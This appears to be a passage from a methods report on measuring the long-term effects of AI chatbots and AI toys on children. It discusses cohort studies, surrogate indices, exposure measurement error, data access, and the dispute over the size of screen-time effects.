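| HBCD | Over 7,000 families planned | From pregnancy through early childhood | From birth | Released yearly; 3,605 participants in release 2.1 |
| Generation New Era | 30,000 children born in 2026 | 9–11 months and 3–4 years, so far | From birth | Second round of visits around 2029–30 |

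ABCD will produce results soonest. According to the NBDC Data Hub, which distributes its data, the current release includes most results other than brain scans through the seventh-year visit. Those visits took place between about 2023 and 2025, when many of the teenagers must have been using chatbots, but the published list of screen questions through that year includes none about chatbots. The closest question is about searching or browsing the internet, which teenagers might or might not take to include chatbots. The study also logs which apps some participants open on their phones, so researchers may be able to reconstruct some of the chatbot use.

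ABCD is better timed for measuring outcomes than exposure. Nora Volkow, who conceived the study, said in May 2026 that the burden of mental illness becomes visible at around 18. The published data then ended at 15 or 16, so the next releases will cover the ages that matter most for depression. But most of these children were past 13 when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so ABCD can provide little evidence about the effects of starting to confide in a chatbot at 11 or 12, the ages at which girls seemed most sensitive to social media.

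HBCD and Generation New Era begin early enough to study AI toys, or parents who talk to a chatbot while looking after a baby. HBCD's visit at 16 to 32 months includes questionnaires on temperament, relations with other children and self-control, according to the HBCD Study's *HBCD Protocol Summary* (2026). AI exposure could plausibly affect all of these, but the study can test this only if it also records the exposure. Generation New Era aims to explore how technological change affects early childhood, according to Research Live's *Birth cohort study set to research new generation of babies*, so questions about AI would suit it. Its organisers planned a pilot for August and September 2026. Adding a question now takes little effort, and in ten years nobody will be able to reconstruct what a baby's toys said to it.

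The British children will not turn 12 until 2038, though. The Health Research Authority's *Generation New Era* lists the study's duration as just under five years, so following them into adolescence will probably need new funding. None of the three studies includes children who are 8 to 12 today, many of whom already use chatbots.

A study's size limits how small an effect it can detect. If half of the 30,000 British children have an exposure, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect is a *d* of about 0.03. If only 1.1% have it, which is the share of young Americans who ask chatbots for mental health advice daily or almost daily, the exposed group is 330 children and the smallest reliably detectable effect is about 0.15. For such rare and possibly high-risk use, it makes more sense to recruit the users directly. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* proposes doing this with adolescents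 who already have suicidal thoughts, some of them recruited from hospital wards, and measuring their chatbot use, symptoms and treatment often enough to see changes from week to week. Since suicidal thoughts are common in that group and can change quickly, such a study could produce results within a year or two.

### When the product changes before the result arrives

A cohort study of a delayed harm takes as long as the harm takes to appear. If a team recruits 12-year-olds in 2027 and tests their social skills at 20, it will have results in 2035, and by then developers will have replaced the chatbot many times. Survey questions also become dated. Early versions of the questions in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study mention iPods and list Facebook, Twitter and Instagram as examples of social networks, while later versions add Snapchat and TikTok.

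Volkow faced a milder form of the problem when she planned the ABCD study. An early plan was to start in pregnancy, but American states were beginning to legalise marijuana, and she chose to start with 10-year-olds because "I felt we did not have the luxury of time". This gave her answers about teenage marijuana use sooner, but the study didn't collect data during the first nine years of development.

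DES, like lead, stayed the same substance, so findings about women born in the 1950s apply to anyone who was exposed. Chatbots change, so findings that arrive years after people used an old one will apply only partly to newer ones, and how much will depend on what caused the harm.

Findings about a discontinued chatbot can still apply to later ones if they identify how the harm occurred. Suppose a cohort study finds in 2035 that confiding in a chatbot every night at ages 12 and 13 lowered social skill scores by two points. If 1.5 of those points came from spending less time with friends, and half a point from one version's tendency to agree with everything, then a later chatbot that takes up as many evenings but argues back should lower scores by about 1.5 points. Findings about patterns of use can also apply to later versions. If children who used the chatbot only for homework lost nothing,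 while those who confided in it nightly lost two points whichever of several successive versions they used, it is a fair guess that confiding matters more than the version.

For this to work, the team has to measure the mechanism from the start. If it recorded only brand names and minutes of use, it would find the two points but could not divide them. It also needs to ask how often the children see friends and whether they make up after quarrels. It should recruit new 12-year-olds every year or two so that it can compare versions of the AI.

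A result about a discontinued product is also useful to the people who used it. Doctors have generally advised DES daughters to have a yearly examination for cancer and abnormal cells, though nobody has prescribed the drug to pregnant women for decades. If the cohort study showed that the girl had missed out on practice repairing friendships, someone could still help her get that practice at 20.

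### Surrogate outcomes and the surrogate index

One way to get an earlier answer is to use a *surrogate outcome*, an early measurement that stands in for an outcome that takes years to observe. Suppose AI toys lower children's vocabulary at age 5 by 0.05 standard deviations. Older cohorts show that children whose vocabulary at 5 is one standard deviation higher score 0.4 standard deviations higher in reading at 16. The predicted effect on reading at 16 is then

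−0.05 × 0.4 = −0.02.

Measuring the effect at age 5, rather than directly at 16, shortens the study by eleven years. It also requires far fewer children, since detecting an effect of 0.02 at 16 would take about six times as many as detecting one of 0.05 at 5.

A single early measure rarely captures everything that matters, so the economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining many into a *surrogate index*. For example, a team could use data from an older cohort followed from 5 to 16 to fit a formula that predicts reading at 16 from vocabulary, attention, memory and family background at 5. It would then measure the same things in a new trial of AI toys and use the formula to predict each child's reading at 16. The estimated long-term effect is the difference in average prediction between children given the toys and those who weren't.

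*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. The first, and the only one a randomised trial secures, is that exposure in the new study is as good as random once the recorded background traits are taken into account. The second, called *surrogacy*, is that once the early measures and background traits are known, also knowing the exposure would not help predict the later outcome. The third, called *comparability*, is that the link between early measures and later outcome is the same in the old cohort as in the new study.

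The table shows how the vocabulary example can go wrong. All the effects are invented and in standard deviations.

| What actually happens | Vocabulary at 5 | Predicted reading at 16 | True reading at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the harm passes through vocabulary | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| The toy also shortens children's attention, which costs a further 0.06 at 16 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| The children catch up at school by age 8 | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0 |
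| Half of vocabulary's link with reading is due to family background | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| The harm begins at 12, when pupils let the AI do their reading | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |

Measuring attention as well as vocabulary would fix the problem in the second row, which is the reason for using an index. The family background problem is harder to solve. Educated parents give children a larger vocabulary and also help them read later, so part of the 0.4 would remain even if vocabulary had no effect on later reading. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that this kind of confounding can occur even when the whole effect passes through the early measures, and that the prediction then overstates the true effect.

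The prediction can even have the wrong sign, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. A toy that raised vocabulary by 0.05 but lowered later reading by 0.06 through shorter attention would look helpful at age 5 and lower reading by 0.04 overall at 16.

In women exposed to DES before birth, an early sign identified only part of the later harm. When doctors first examined these women, about half had abnormal vaginal tissue, which was more common after early and heavy exposure. By age 45, 40.8% of the exposed women with this sign had experienced infertility, compared with 26.3% of the exposed women without it and 15.2% of unexposed women. On these figures, about 30% of the extra infertility occurred in women whose early examination looked normal, so using the tissue changes as a surrogate would have led doctors to wrongly reassure them.

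The method has worked in business. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared index predictions with a company's actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the predicted effect was indistinguishable from the real one. But the 18-month total includes revenue from the early months, so part of the outcome was already known, and customers probably change less in a year and a half than children do between 5 and 16. Companies usually work with even shorter periods. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which draws on industry practice, defines a short-run effect as one measured after seven days or the length of a typical experiment.

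For children, the ABCD study could supply the older data, since it will soon link tests at age 10 with diagnoses at 19 or 20. A team could measure a chatbot's effect on the same tests in a one-year trial, then use the ABCD data to predict its effect on depression at 20. The main weakness would be comparability, because most of the ABCD children learned to read, write and make friends before chatbots existed. A skill that mattered a great deal to them may matter less, or more, to children who can have an AI do part of the work.

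A team can find out early whether a prediction is failing. In the vocabulary example, it could test the same children again at 8. If the gap had closed, the predicted −0.02 would be too pessimistic, and if their attention had fallen behind by then, it would probably be too optimistic.

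## Measuring how much AI a child has been exposed to

Researchers studying lead could measure a child's exposure with one blood test, which added up the lead from every source. Nobody can add up AI exposure this way. One child has a chatbot write her essays, another confides in one at night, and a toddler owns a toy that talks with him. Another child watches AI-generated videos, and another has never opened a chatbot but reads the AI summaries above search results. An hour of one kind can't be counted as equal to an hour of another, because one may help a child while the other does harm.

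*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 chatbot users. Those who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being. But at the same intensity, those who used them mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users. The survey can't show what caused either pattern, but a study that recorded only the amount of use would have missed the link with companionship.

### What a record of exposure needs

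A usable record covers what the child uses AI for, how much they use it, the age they started, what that use replaces, and which version of the product they use.

An app's name is a poor guide to how children use it. In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues analysed what 3,363 young Americans typed into chatbot apps between January and September 2025. They used a language model to sort the text by theme and checked the results against human coding. Children used the apps as tools, for instance for homework, on 62% of the days when they used them. Sexual role-play appeared on 15% of these days, and requests for help with sadness or anxiety on 3%. Role-play was common on apps sold as companions, but more than 450 users treated ChatGPT as a friend.

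What children used AI for also changed with age. Tool use appeared on 80% of days at ages 16 and 17 but on only about half of days among children under 12, and sexual role-play appeared on 11% to 19% of the younger children's days. Researchers who measured only hours might therefore find a larger effect at 11 than at 16 and mistake a difference in use for a sensitive period. The age gap may be exaggerated, though, because the data came from a parental monitoring app, and parents may be more likely to monitor a young child they already worry about.

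Half of these users typed into a chatbot app on four days or fewer in nine months, while one did so on 247 days. Asking only whether a child has ever used a chatbot would put them all in the same group.

Age at first use is easy to record at the time and hard to recover later. A 16-year-old may not remember whether she started at 11 or 13, and researchers looking for a sensitive period need to know which.

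What AI displaces depends on what the child would otherwise have done. *Adolescent Health and Generative AI* (2026), a commentary in a paediatrics journal, lists sleep, physical activity and human contact among the things AI may displace. A phone log can show that a child messaged a chatbot at one in the morning, but not whether she would otherwise have been asleep or watching videos, so researchers have to measure other activities too.

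The app's version matters because an update can change how it behaves. *I am here for you* (2025) compared two scripted chatbot conversations with a young adolescent whose classmates had ignored their ideas. The conversations were almost the same length, but in one the chatbot talked like a friend, and in the other it said that AI has no feelings. The friendlier style appealed especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents.

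A chatbot's design can also change what people ask it for. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) analysed messages from a three-week trial in which 1,015 Americans used a chatbot that flattered them, one that challenged them or one that did neither. People asked for a judgement or decision in about 5.5% of messages to the flattering and challenging chatbots, compared with 4.4% for the one that did neither.

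### How errors shrink an effect

Most studies ask people how much they use a technology. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 66 comparisons between people's answers and logs, mostly of phone and social media use. The answers and logs correlated at 0.38. Only three of 49 average estimates came within 5% of the logged average, and the rest were evenly split between overestimates and underestimates. Only two of the 66 correlations came from adolescents and none concerned chatbots, so we can only guess whether the 0.38 figure applies to children's AI use.

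If the errors in people's answers are random, a study will observe the true correlation multiplied by the correlation between reported and real use. Treating the logs as real use, a true correlation of 0.10 between chatbot use and low mood would appear as

0.10 × 0.38 = 0.038.

A study needs about 7.85/*r*² people to detect a correlation *r* with the usual 80% power. This is the earlier rule for *d*, rewritten for correlations. Detecting a correlation of 0.10 takes about 785 people, and detecting one of 0.038 takes about 5,400, or seven times as many.

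The estimated effect of each extra hour shrinks even more. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* gives the shrinkage factor as the variance of real use divided by the sum of the variances of real use and the errors. With a correlation of 0.38, this is 0.38², or 0.14. Teenagers whose answers differ by an hour would differ in real use by only about nine minutes on average. If each real hour lowered a test score by two points, the study would report a loss of about 0.3 points per reported hour.

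Logs also contain errors. Parry and colleagues note that some tools count an app running in the background as active use. If logs correlate with real use at 0.8, self-reports correlate with it at 0.38/0.8, or about 0.48, and the study needs four to five times as many people, not seven. *Estimating measurement quality in digital trace data and surveys* (Cernat et al., 2024) avoids treating logs as the truth by collecting logs and self-reports from the same people and estimating the errors in each.

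### Errors that create or reverse an effect

Random errors hide effects, but errors that depend on the outcome can make an effect appear where there is none. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* points out that such errors can bias a result in either direction. This may well happen with technology use, since Parry and colleagues cite a study in which the size of people's errors depended on their well-being.

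If happy and unhappy teenagers both use chatbots for 30 minutes a day but the unhappy ones report 45, a survey will wrongly find that unhappy teenagers use chatbots more. If the standard deviation of the answers is 60 minutes, the false gap is a *d* of 0.25, which is larger than most of the real effects researchers are looking for. The error could also go the other way if unhappy teenagers are embarrassed about confiding in a chatbot and understate their use.

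*Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* warns that asking about exposure and outcome in the same questionnaire adds to the risk of finding a false link between them. A teenager in a low mood may answer more negatively about everything, including how much time she wastes on her phone. Measuring use from a log and mood from a questionnaire avoids this problem.

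People are also poor at reporting what they use chatbots for. Of 52 people who donated their chat histories to Cheng and colleagues, only 12 correctly picked their most common type of personal request. They overestimated how often they asked for help thinking a question through and underestimated how often they asked the chatbot to decide. Some may have interpreted the categories differently from how the software applied them, but 92% agreed afterwards that the software's report was accurate.

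### Comparing the sources

Each way of collecting data captures a different part of the exposure.

| Source | What it captures best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Motives, feelings and other activities | Accurate amounts, and AI the child didn't notice |
| Diary | The purpose of each session and what came before it | Days the child forgets or gives up recording |
| Device monitoring | Times, dates and apps | Motives, other people's devices and often the chatbot's replies |
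| Donated chat logs | The words on both sides | Children who refuse, and deleted chats |
| Provider records | Every session and the exact version | The child's real age, rival products and life offline |

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of device records on children. It uses data from Aura, the same parental monitoring app, on 6,488 American children aged 4 to 17 between September 2024 and April 2025. The app recorded what children typed on a special keyboard, plus network traffic for ChatGPT. Overall, 31.9% of the children had used a generative AI app. The minutes in the table are averages for users only.

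| Age | Children | Had used a generative AI app | Median minutes a day | Mean minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | 215 | 5.6% | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 8–9 | 522 | 9.4% | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| 10–12 | 2,366 | 20.5% | 0.14 | 2.50 |
| 13–14 | 2,139 | 42.0% | 0.17 | 2.45 |
| 15–17 | 1,246 | 50.4% | 0.28 | 2.33 |

The typical user spent about 11 seconds a day, while the heaviest averaged nearly three hours. A few heavy users raise the mean, which is as high for children aged 10 to 12 as for those aged 15 to 17. About one child in eight had used an app between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m., and one in five had used one during school hours.

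These times are probably too low. The keyboard mainly measures typing, so a child who types a question in ten seconds and reads the answer for five minutes is recorded as using AI for ten seconds. The study left out voice conversations, chatbots inside other apps such as Snapchat, and anything done in a web browser, which may be where much of the homework happens. It would also miss any use of talking toys.

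The sample is also unusual, since every family had installed a monitoring service and most presumably paid for it. The researchers knew each child's year of birth but not their sex, income or ethnicity, so they couldn't check how well the children represented the country. Their figure for ages 15 to 17 matches an earlier national survey, in which 51% of 13- to 18-year-olds reported using chatbots. But if the logs missed browser use, the match may be partly a coincidence. The records are also out of date, because chatbot use is growing so fast.

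Donated chat logs can fill some of these gaps. *YouthSafe* (2025) collected 344 conversations from 15 people aged 13 to 21, including some with the chatbots in Snapchat and Meta's apps. These logs show what happens in a conversation, but 15 people are far too few to measure a small effect. Larger studies have trouble persuading people to donate. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, only 237 of the 1,131 participants did so, and in that group more intense use was no longer associated with higher well-being. The study corrected statistically for who donates, but such corrections rest on assumptions that are hard to check.

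### The vanishing unexposed group

Better records won't increase the number of children who have never used AI, and comparing users with non-users takes more participants when the groups are unequal in size. Detecting a *d* of 0.1 takes about 3,100 people in total if the groups are equal, about 8,700 if 90% are users, and about 40,000 if 98% are.

Some supposed non-users are also exposed. If 64% of 13- and 14-year-olds used chatbots, as Pew found for American teenagers in general, but device records showed only 42%, then 38% of the apparent non-users would be users. A true difference of 0.1 between users and non-users would shrink to about 0.06. Maheux and colleagues face this problem in their study of typed messages, because a day without data may mean that the child didn't use a chatbot or that she had switched off the keyboard. AI in search results and video feeds makes children with no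 exposure even rarer, and friends' use may affect even a child who avoids AI entirely.

The children who still don't use AI will be increasingly unusual. They may have strict parents, no phone or a strong dislike of technology, and any of these could affect their mood or schoolwork.

When every child has had some exposure to AI, researchers can compare different amounts and kinds of use, as lead researchers compared children with more and less lead when every child had some. These comparisons can show whether confiding in an AI every night does more harm than occasional homework help, but not the effect of something every child gets in the same amount. To measure that effect, researchers need data from before the exposure becomes universal, and there is still some time to collect it from young children.

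### Privacy and access to company data

The most informative records are also the most private. A girl who tells a chatbot about a quarrel also reveals things about her friends, who never agreed to take part in a study. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), a study of young people's donated social media messages, replaced the names of conversation partners with numbered labels, and no researcher read the messages. It still treated removing identities as a way to reduce risk, not a guarantee of anonymity.

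The Aura studies relied on parents' acceptance of the terms of service as consent, and an ethics board waived any further consent, including the children's own. Maheux and colleagues argue that this removes self-selection, but it does so only among families who had already chosen the app. Children can also switch off the keyboard, and those with the most explicit conversations probably have the most reason to.

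If a company removes identities from children's chats to protect their privacy, nobody can link a child's chats at 12 to the same person's test results at 20. A study of delayed harm needs a protected key that connects the two, and permission to keep that key for years.

Companies hold the most complete records. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI linked users' answers to a short survey with their accounts, and software classified the emotional content of their conversations so that people didn't have to read them. The same design could in principle work for teenagers. But a provider knows only the age a user declares, and children under 13 have a reason to lie about it. The company also decides which questions researchers can use its data to answer. Aura gave university researchers access through a partnership, and five of the eight people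 who wrote the 2026 paper on app use worked for the company.

Regulators can require companies to disclose more. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children, but the agency doesn't have to share the underlying records with researchers. Since October 2025, the European Union's Digital Services Act has let approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks, including risks to minors. The rule covers a chatbot only if it belongs to a service that the European Commission has designated as very large, so a small companion app popular with twelve-year-olds could fall outside it.

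## The dispute over the size of screen-time effects

Psychologists have argued for years about how strongly screen time is linked to teenagers' mental health. One side describes a link about as strong as the one between eating potatoes and well-being, while the other describes a doubled risk of depression, though both rely partly on the same survey of British 14-year-olds. Researchers who study chatbots will face many of the same choices about how to analyze their data.

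### Running every defensible analysis

Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed three surveys covering 355,358 adolescents. Two of them, the Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey and Monitoring the Future, are American. The third, the Millennium Cohort Study, follows British children born in late 2000 and early 2001, who were about 14 when they answered the questions.

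Surveys like Monitoring the Future ask so many questions about mood that researchers can define well-being in many ways. That survey has 13 such questions, and earlier papers measured depression or self-esteem with different selections of them. Researchers who choose questions after seeing the data may unknowingly pick the ones that show what they expected.

A *specification curve* guards against this by showing the results from every defensible way of analysing the same data. Simonsohn and colleagues, who invented the method, tried it on a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Of the 1,728 reasonable analyses they counted, most pointed in the same direction as the original claim, but few were statistically significant.

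Orben (2019), in *Teens, Screens and Well-Being*, the doctoral thesis that includes the screen-time study, sets out the steps. She began by listing the choices an analyst must make. In the British cohort, well-being could be the average of any combination of 24 questions that the teenagers answered, or of 25 that their parents answered. Technology use could be any of five measures or their average. The analysis could include a set of control variables, such as household income, or leave them out. That gives

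(2²⁴ + 2²⁵ − 2) × 6 × 2 = 603,979,752

possible analyses. The American surveys allowed 372 and 40,966. Orben ran all of the American ones and 20,004 of the British ones, mostly random combinations of questions.

Each analysis produced a coefficient, the number of standard deviations by which well-being differs when technology use is one standard deviation higher. The coefficients, sorted from most negative to most positive, form the curve. The median coefficient was −0.035 in one American survey, −0.005 in the other, and −0.032 in the British cohort.

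Orben then tested whether chance could have produced curves like these. She removed the estimated effect of technology from each teenager's score, which created data with no link, and repeated the whole procedure on 500 random samples of it. None gave a median as large as the real one, so chance almost certainly doesn't explain the link, although confounding still could.

To judge the size of the link between technology use and well-being, she ran the same analyses on other parts of teenagers' lives. For each part that had a negative link with well-being, the table shows the strength of that link as a multiple of the link for technology use.

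| Factor | Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey | British cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Being bullied | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Smoking marijuana | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Binge drinking | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Being arrested | – | 1.0 |
| Wearing glasses | – | 1.5 |
| Eating potatoes | 0.9 | – |

Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variance in well-being, and Orben and Przybylski concluded that effects this small do not warrant a change in policy. Orben qualified this conclusion with "probably" in her thesis, submitted a few months after the article.

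The comparisons are weaker support for that conclusion than they seem. In the British cohort, binge drinking and being arrested had about the same link with well-being as technology use, yet few people would say that binge drinking among 14-year-olds is too minor for policy to address. The correlation between wearing glasses and lower well-being also doesn't mean that taking away teenagers' glasses would make them happier. Policy should depend on how much well-being would change if technology use changed, which a correlation may overstate or understate.

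The median also gives a random mixture of mood questions the same weight as a questionnaire that psychologists have tested, so it shows the result of a typical analysis, which may differ from that of the best one.

### The decisions that the critics contest

Jean Twenge, a psychologist whose earlier work Orben and Przybylski had criticised, and Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who later wrote *The Anxious Generation*, replied that such analyses make a real harm look smaller than it is. In a commentary, Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020) list six decisions that they say had this effect in *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, a companion paper in which Orben and Przybylski used time diaries from 17,247 adolescents in Ireland, Britain and the United States. Several of the objections also apply to the larger study, whose British results, below, show how much some of these decisions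 matter.

| Analyses of the British cohort | Median coefficient | Median variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.032 | 0.4% |
| Social media only | −0.056 | 0.9% |
| Electronic games only | 0.013 | Under 0.1% |
| Well-being as teenagers report it | −0.046 | 0.8% |
| Well-being as parents report it | About 0 | 0.3% |
| Without control variables | −0.068 | 0.5% |
| With control variables | −0.005 | 0.1% |

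The median variance explained can be well above zero even when the median coefficient is close to zero, because squaring makes negative links count the same as positive ones.

One objection is that Orben and Przybylski grouped social media with television and phone calls as screen time. The table supports this objection, since social media alone had nearly twice the coefficient of all technology together, and games had a slightly positive one. Twenge and colleagues also object that 80% of the variables in the diary study recorded only whether a teenager did an activity, while they expect harm from heavy use. This matters less for the larger study, where most questions were about hours or frequency.

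They also object to combining boys and girls, because they found stronger links for girls. A later British cohort study, *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents*, found that the link with depressive symptoms was stronger in girls, but the link with anxiety was not.

The next objection is that a correlation measures how well a straight line fits, but light users often report higher well-being than both non-users and heavy users. A straight line drawn through such a curve is nearly flat. A small correlation can easily hide a difference like the one in the Irish diaries, where 12.0% of heavy weekday users had adjustment problems, compared with 6.4% of light users.

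Twenge and colleagues also say that Orben and Przybylski left out relevant outcomes without explanation, including questions about kindness to others, on which heavy gamers scored poorly. That applies only to the diary study, because the larger one included these questions.

The most consequential objection concerns the control variables. Adjusting for family income makes sense, because poverty may both increase screen use and lower mood. But Orben and Przybylski also adjusted for how close teenagers were to their parents. If heavy screen use leads a girl to quarrel with her parents, and the quarrels make her unhappy, comparing her only with girls who are equally close to their parents will hide part of the harm. Closeness would then be a *mediator*, a step between cause and effect. They also adjusted for parents' distress, which could be a *collider*, something that both screen use and a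 child's unhappiness affect. Adjusting for a collider can distort the link between the two. Their measure of attitudes to school included a question about how often the pupil felt unhappy there, so adjusting for it partly adjusted for the outcome itself.

Adjusting for control variables cut the British coefficient from −0.068 to −0.005, which removed almost all of the link. Part of that drop came from a change in the sample, because the adjusted analyses excluded teenagers with missing answers, which cut the typical sample from 11,018 to 6,566. Adjusting only for uncontroversial traits such as income and ethnicity would probably give a coefficient between −0.068 and −0.005.

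### How the authors answered

Orben concedes that some of the control variables, including closeness to parents, "can be disagreed upon", and she responds by publishing the results both with and without them. She in turn accuses the critics of selective analysis. For social media in Monitoring the Future, the method in a 2017 paper by Twenge and colleagues gave a more negative result than about 88% of the alternatives. The comparison is a little unfair because it uses their version without control variables, while many of the alternatives included them.

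The objection that analyses combine too much came up again in an exchange about a 2024 paper on digital technology. *Two common practices that minimize evidence of risks* calls this "blending" and argues that combining exposures, outcomes and populations one after another can make a clinically relevant association look negligible. Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) replied that critics who made the same complaint about their 2024 work had misunderstood it, and denied having reported results only for all years combined.

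The two sides also disagree about diaries. Orben found that well-being had a weaker link with the hours teenagers recorded in diaries than with the hours they recalled in surveys. She took this as a sign that studies relying on recall may exaggerate the harm. Twenge and colleagues pointed out that the diaries and survey questions often covered different activities. For weekday gaming in Ireland, where both covered the same activity, the correlation between diary and survey hours was 0.33, compared with 0.18 for all activities. Even 0.33 is low, and random errors in measuring screen time would make any real harm look smaller, as they would in reports of chatbot use.

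### How 0.4% of variance and a doubled risk can both be true

Kelly and colleagues (2019) studied 10,904 of the same British 14-year-olds. According to Haidt and Rausch's World Happiness Report chapter, *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026), those who used social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who used it for less than an hour. About a quarter of the girls and a tenth of the boys, or roughly 17.5% of all pupils, used it for five or more hours a day.

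Suppose, for simplicity, that all other pupils have the same rate of depression. If *h* is the share of heavy users, *D* the difference between the two groups' rates, and *p* the rate among all pupils, then heavy use explains

*h*(1 − *h*)*D*² / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

of the variance in who is depressed. The depression rates in the table are invented, but the relative risk is 2 in its first three rows. The last uses a relative risk of 2.65, which Haidt and Rausch give for girls in the same cohort.

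| Heavy users | Depressed among the others | Depressed among heavy users | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5% | 10% | 20% | 1.4% |
| 17.5% | 3% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 10% | 20% | 0.5% |
| 25% (girls only) | 10% | 26.5% | 4.2% |

A doubled risk can explain as little as 0.4% of the variance if the outcome is rare or few people are heavy users. With more typical rates it explains 1.4%, and including other technologies and milder outcomes could easily reduce that to 0.4%. If heavy use caused the whole difference in risk in the first two rows, it would account for about 15% of depression cases in both, even though it explains more than three times as much variance in one row as in the other.

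Exposures with well-established effects can also have very small correlations with outcomes. The Institute for Family Studies' *Six facts about screens and teen mental health* notes that in the Salk polio vaccine trials, vaccination correlated at only 0.01 with whether a child got polio, yet unvaccinated children were more than three times as likely to get it. It also reports a correlation of 0.09 between childhood lead exposure and adult IQ, which is about 0.8% of the variance. Social media alone explained 0.9% in the British cohort. The two percentages are similar, even though the evidence that lead causes harm is far stronger than the evidence that social media does.

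The doubled risk also depends on the choice of comparison group, because it compares the heaviest users with the lightest. *Connected but at Risk* notes that Kelly and colleagues reported changes in depressive symptom scores relative to pupils who used social media for one to three hours a day. A comparison with moderate users is more useful to many parents, who are deciding between two hours and five.

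Haidt and Rausch also extrapolate from a 2022 meta-analysis, which pooled earlier studies and found that the odds of depression rose by 13% for each extra hour of daily use. They calculate that the average American teenager, at about five hours a day, has a risk more than 50% higher than someone with little or no use. This assumes that every extra hour raises the odds by the same proportion. But Haidt also co-wrote the 2020 commentary, which objected to straight-line analyses because light users do best.

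### Averaging across outcomes

In 2022 Jeff Hancock and colleagues pooled 226 studies and found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and overall well-being. That figure averaged six outcomes: depression, anxiety, loneliness, and three kinds of well-being, including social well-being. Haidt and Rausch report the separate correlations as 0.18 with anxiety and 0.13 with depression. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, an article in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, gives 0.13 for anxiety and 0.12 for depression.

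All of these figures can describe the same data. To average the outcomes, researchers must count a link with more anxiety or depression as a link with less well-being, which gives −0.18 for anxiety and −0.13 for depression. If the six outcomes had equal weight, the other four would need to average about +0.09 to bring the overall average to 0.01. The actual weights depended on how many results each outcome had, but positive and negative links can still offset each other. Social media use may be associated with both more anxiety and a better social life, and the average of the two can be close to zero.

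Whether such figures are large depends on how one expresses them. Suppose 15% of teenagers score above a threshold for depression. With a correlation of 0.13, about 18% of those whose use is one standard deviation above average would score above it, compared with 12% of those one standard deviation below. With a correlation of 0.01, the figures would be 15.2% and 14.8%.

An average like this is useful for judging whether teenagers are better or worse off overall, but only if a better social life makes up for more anxiety. It is no use to a doctor worried about depression. A pooled result for chatbots could mislead in the same way if it combined better homework with worse mood.

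### Trials of cutting back

Randomised trials avoid confounding, but researchers have disagreed just as strongly about how to combine them. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in which people cut back on social media or used it briefly. The average effect was *d* = 0.088 (95% confidence interval −0.018 to 0.197), where a positive number means that social media was harmful. Because the interval included zero, Ferguson concluded that the trials undermined claims that cutting back would improve adolescents' mental health.

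Haidt and Rausch regrouped the experiments by length, arguing that people who quit for a day or two feel worse because of withdrawal. In their chapter, they report that trials shorter than a week worsened mental health (*d* = −0.175) and longer ones improved it (0.156). Jané (2024), in *A Statistical Interrogation of "The Case for Causality, Part 1"*, examined an earlier version of this regrouping. That version took a simple average of each group, so a trial with 88 people counted as much as one with 1,661. Jané gave more weight to the more precise trials and added the confidence intervals that Haidt and Rausch had left out.

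| Type of experiment | Number | Simple average | Weighted average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting back for two weeks or more | 10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.01 to 0.36 |
| Cutting back for one week | 6 | 0.09 | 0.15 | −0.10 to 0.41 |
| Cutting back for less than a week | 4 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.44 to 0.10 |
| Brief exposure | 7 | 0.06 | 0.08 | −0.15 to 0.32 |

Every interval includes zero, though the one for the longest trials only just does. Jané also objected that Haidt and Rausch had chosen the groups after seeing the data. The gap between the shortest and longest trials, 0.35, is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it would barely reach statistical significance if they had chosen the groups in advance.

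When Jané treated trial length as a continuous variable, the effect did not change with length. This is weaker evidence against the withdrawal theory than it seems, because one ten-week trial, which found a slightly negative effect, accounts for nearly three quarters of the variation in length. A straight line is also a poor test of a theory in which people feel worse for a few days and then better. In addition, Jané's code lists two trials as one week long that, according to David Stein in After Babel, lasted three and four weeks. Both found benefits from cutting back, so correcting their lengths would make the line slope upwards a little, but by a rough calculation the slope would stay well within its margin of error.

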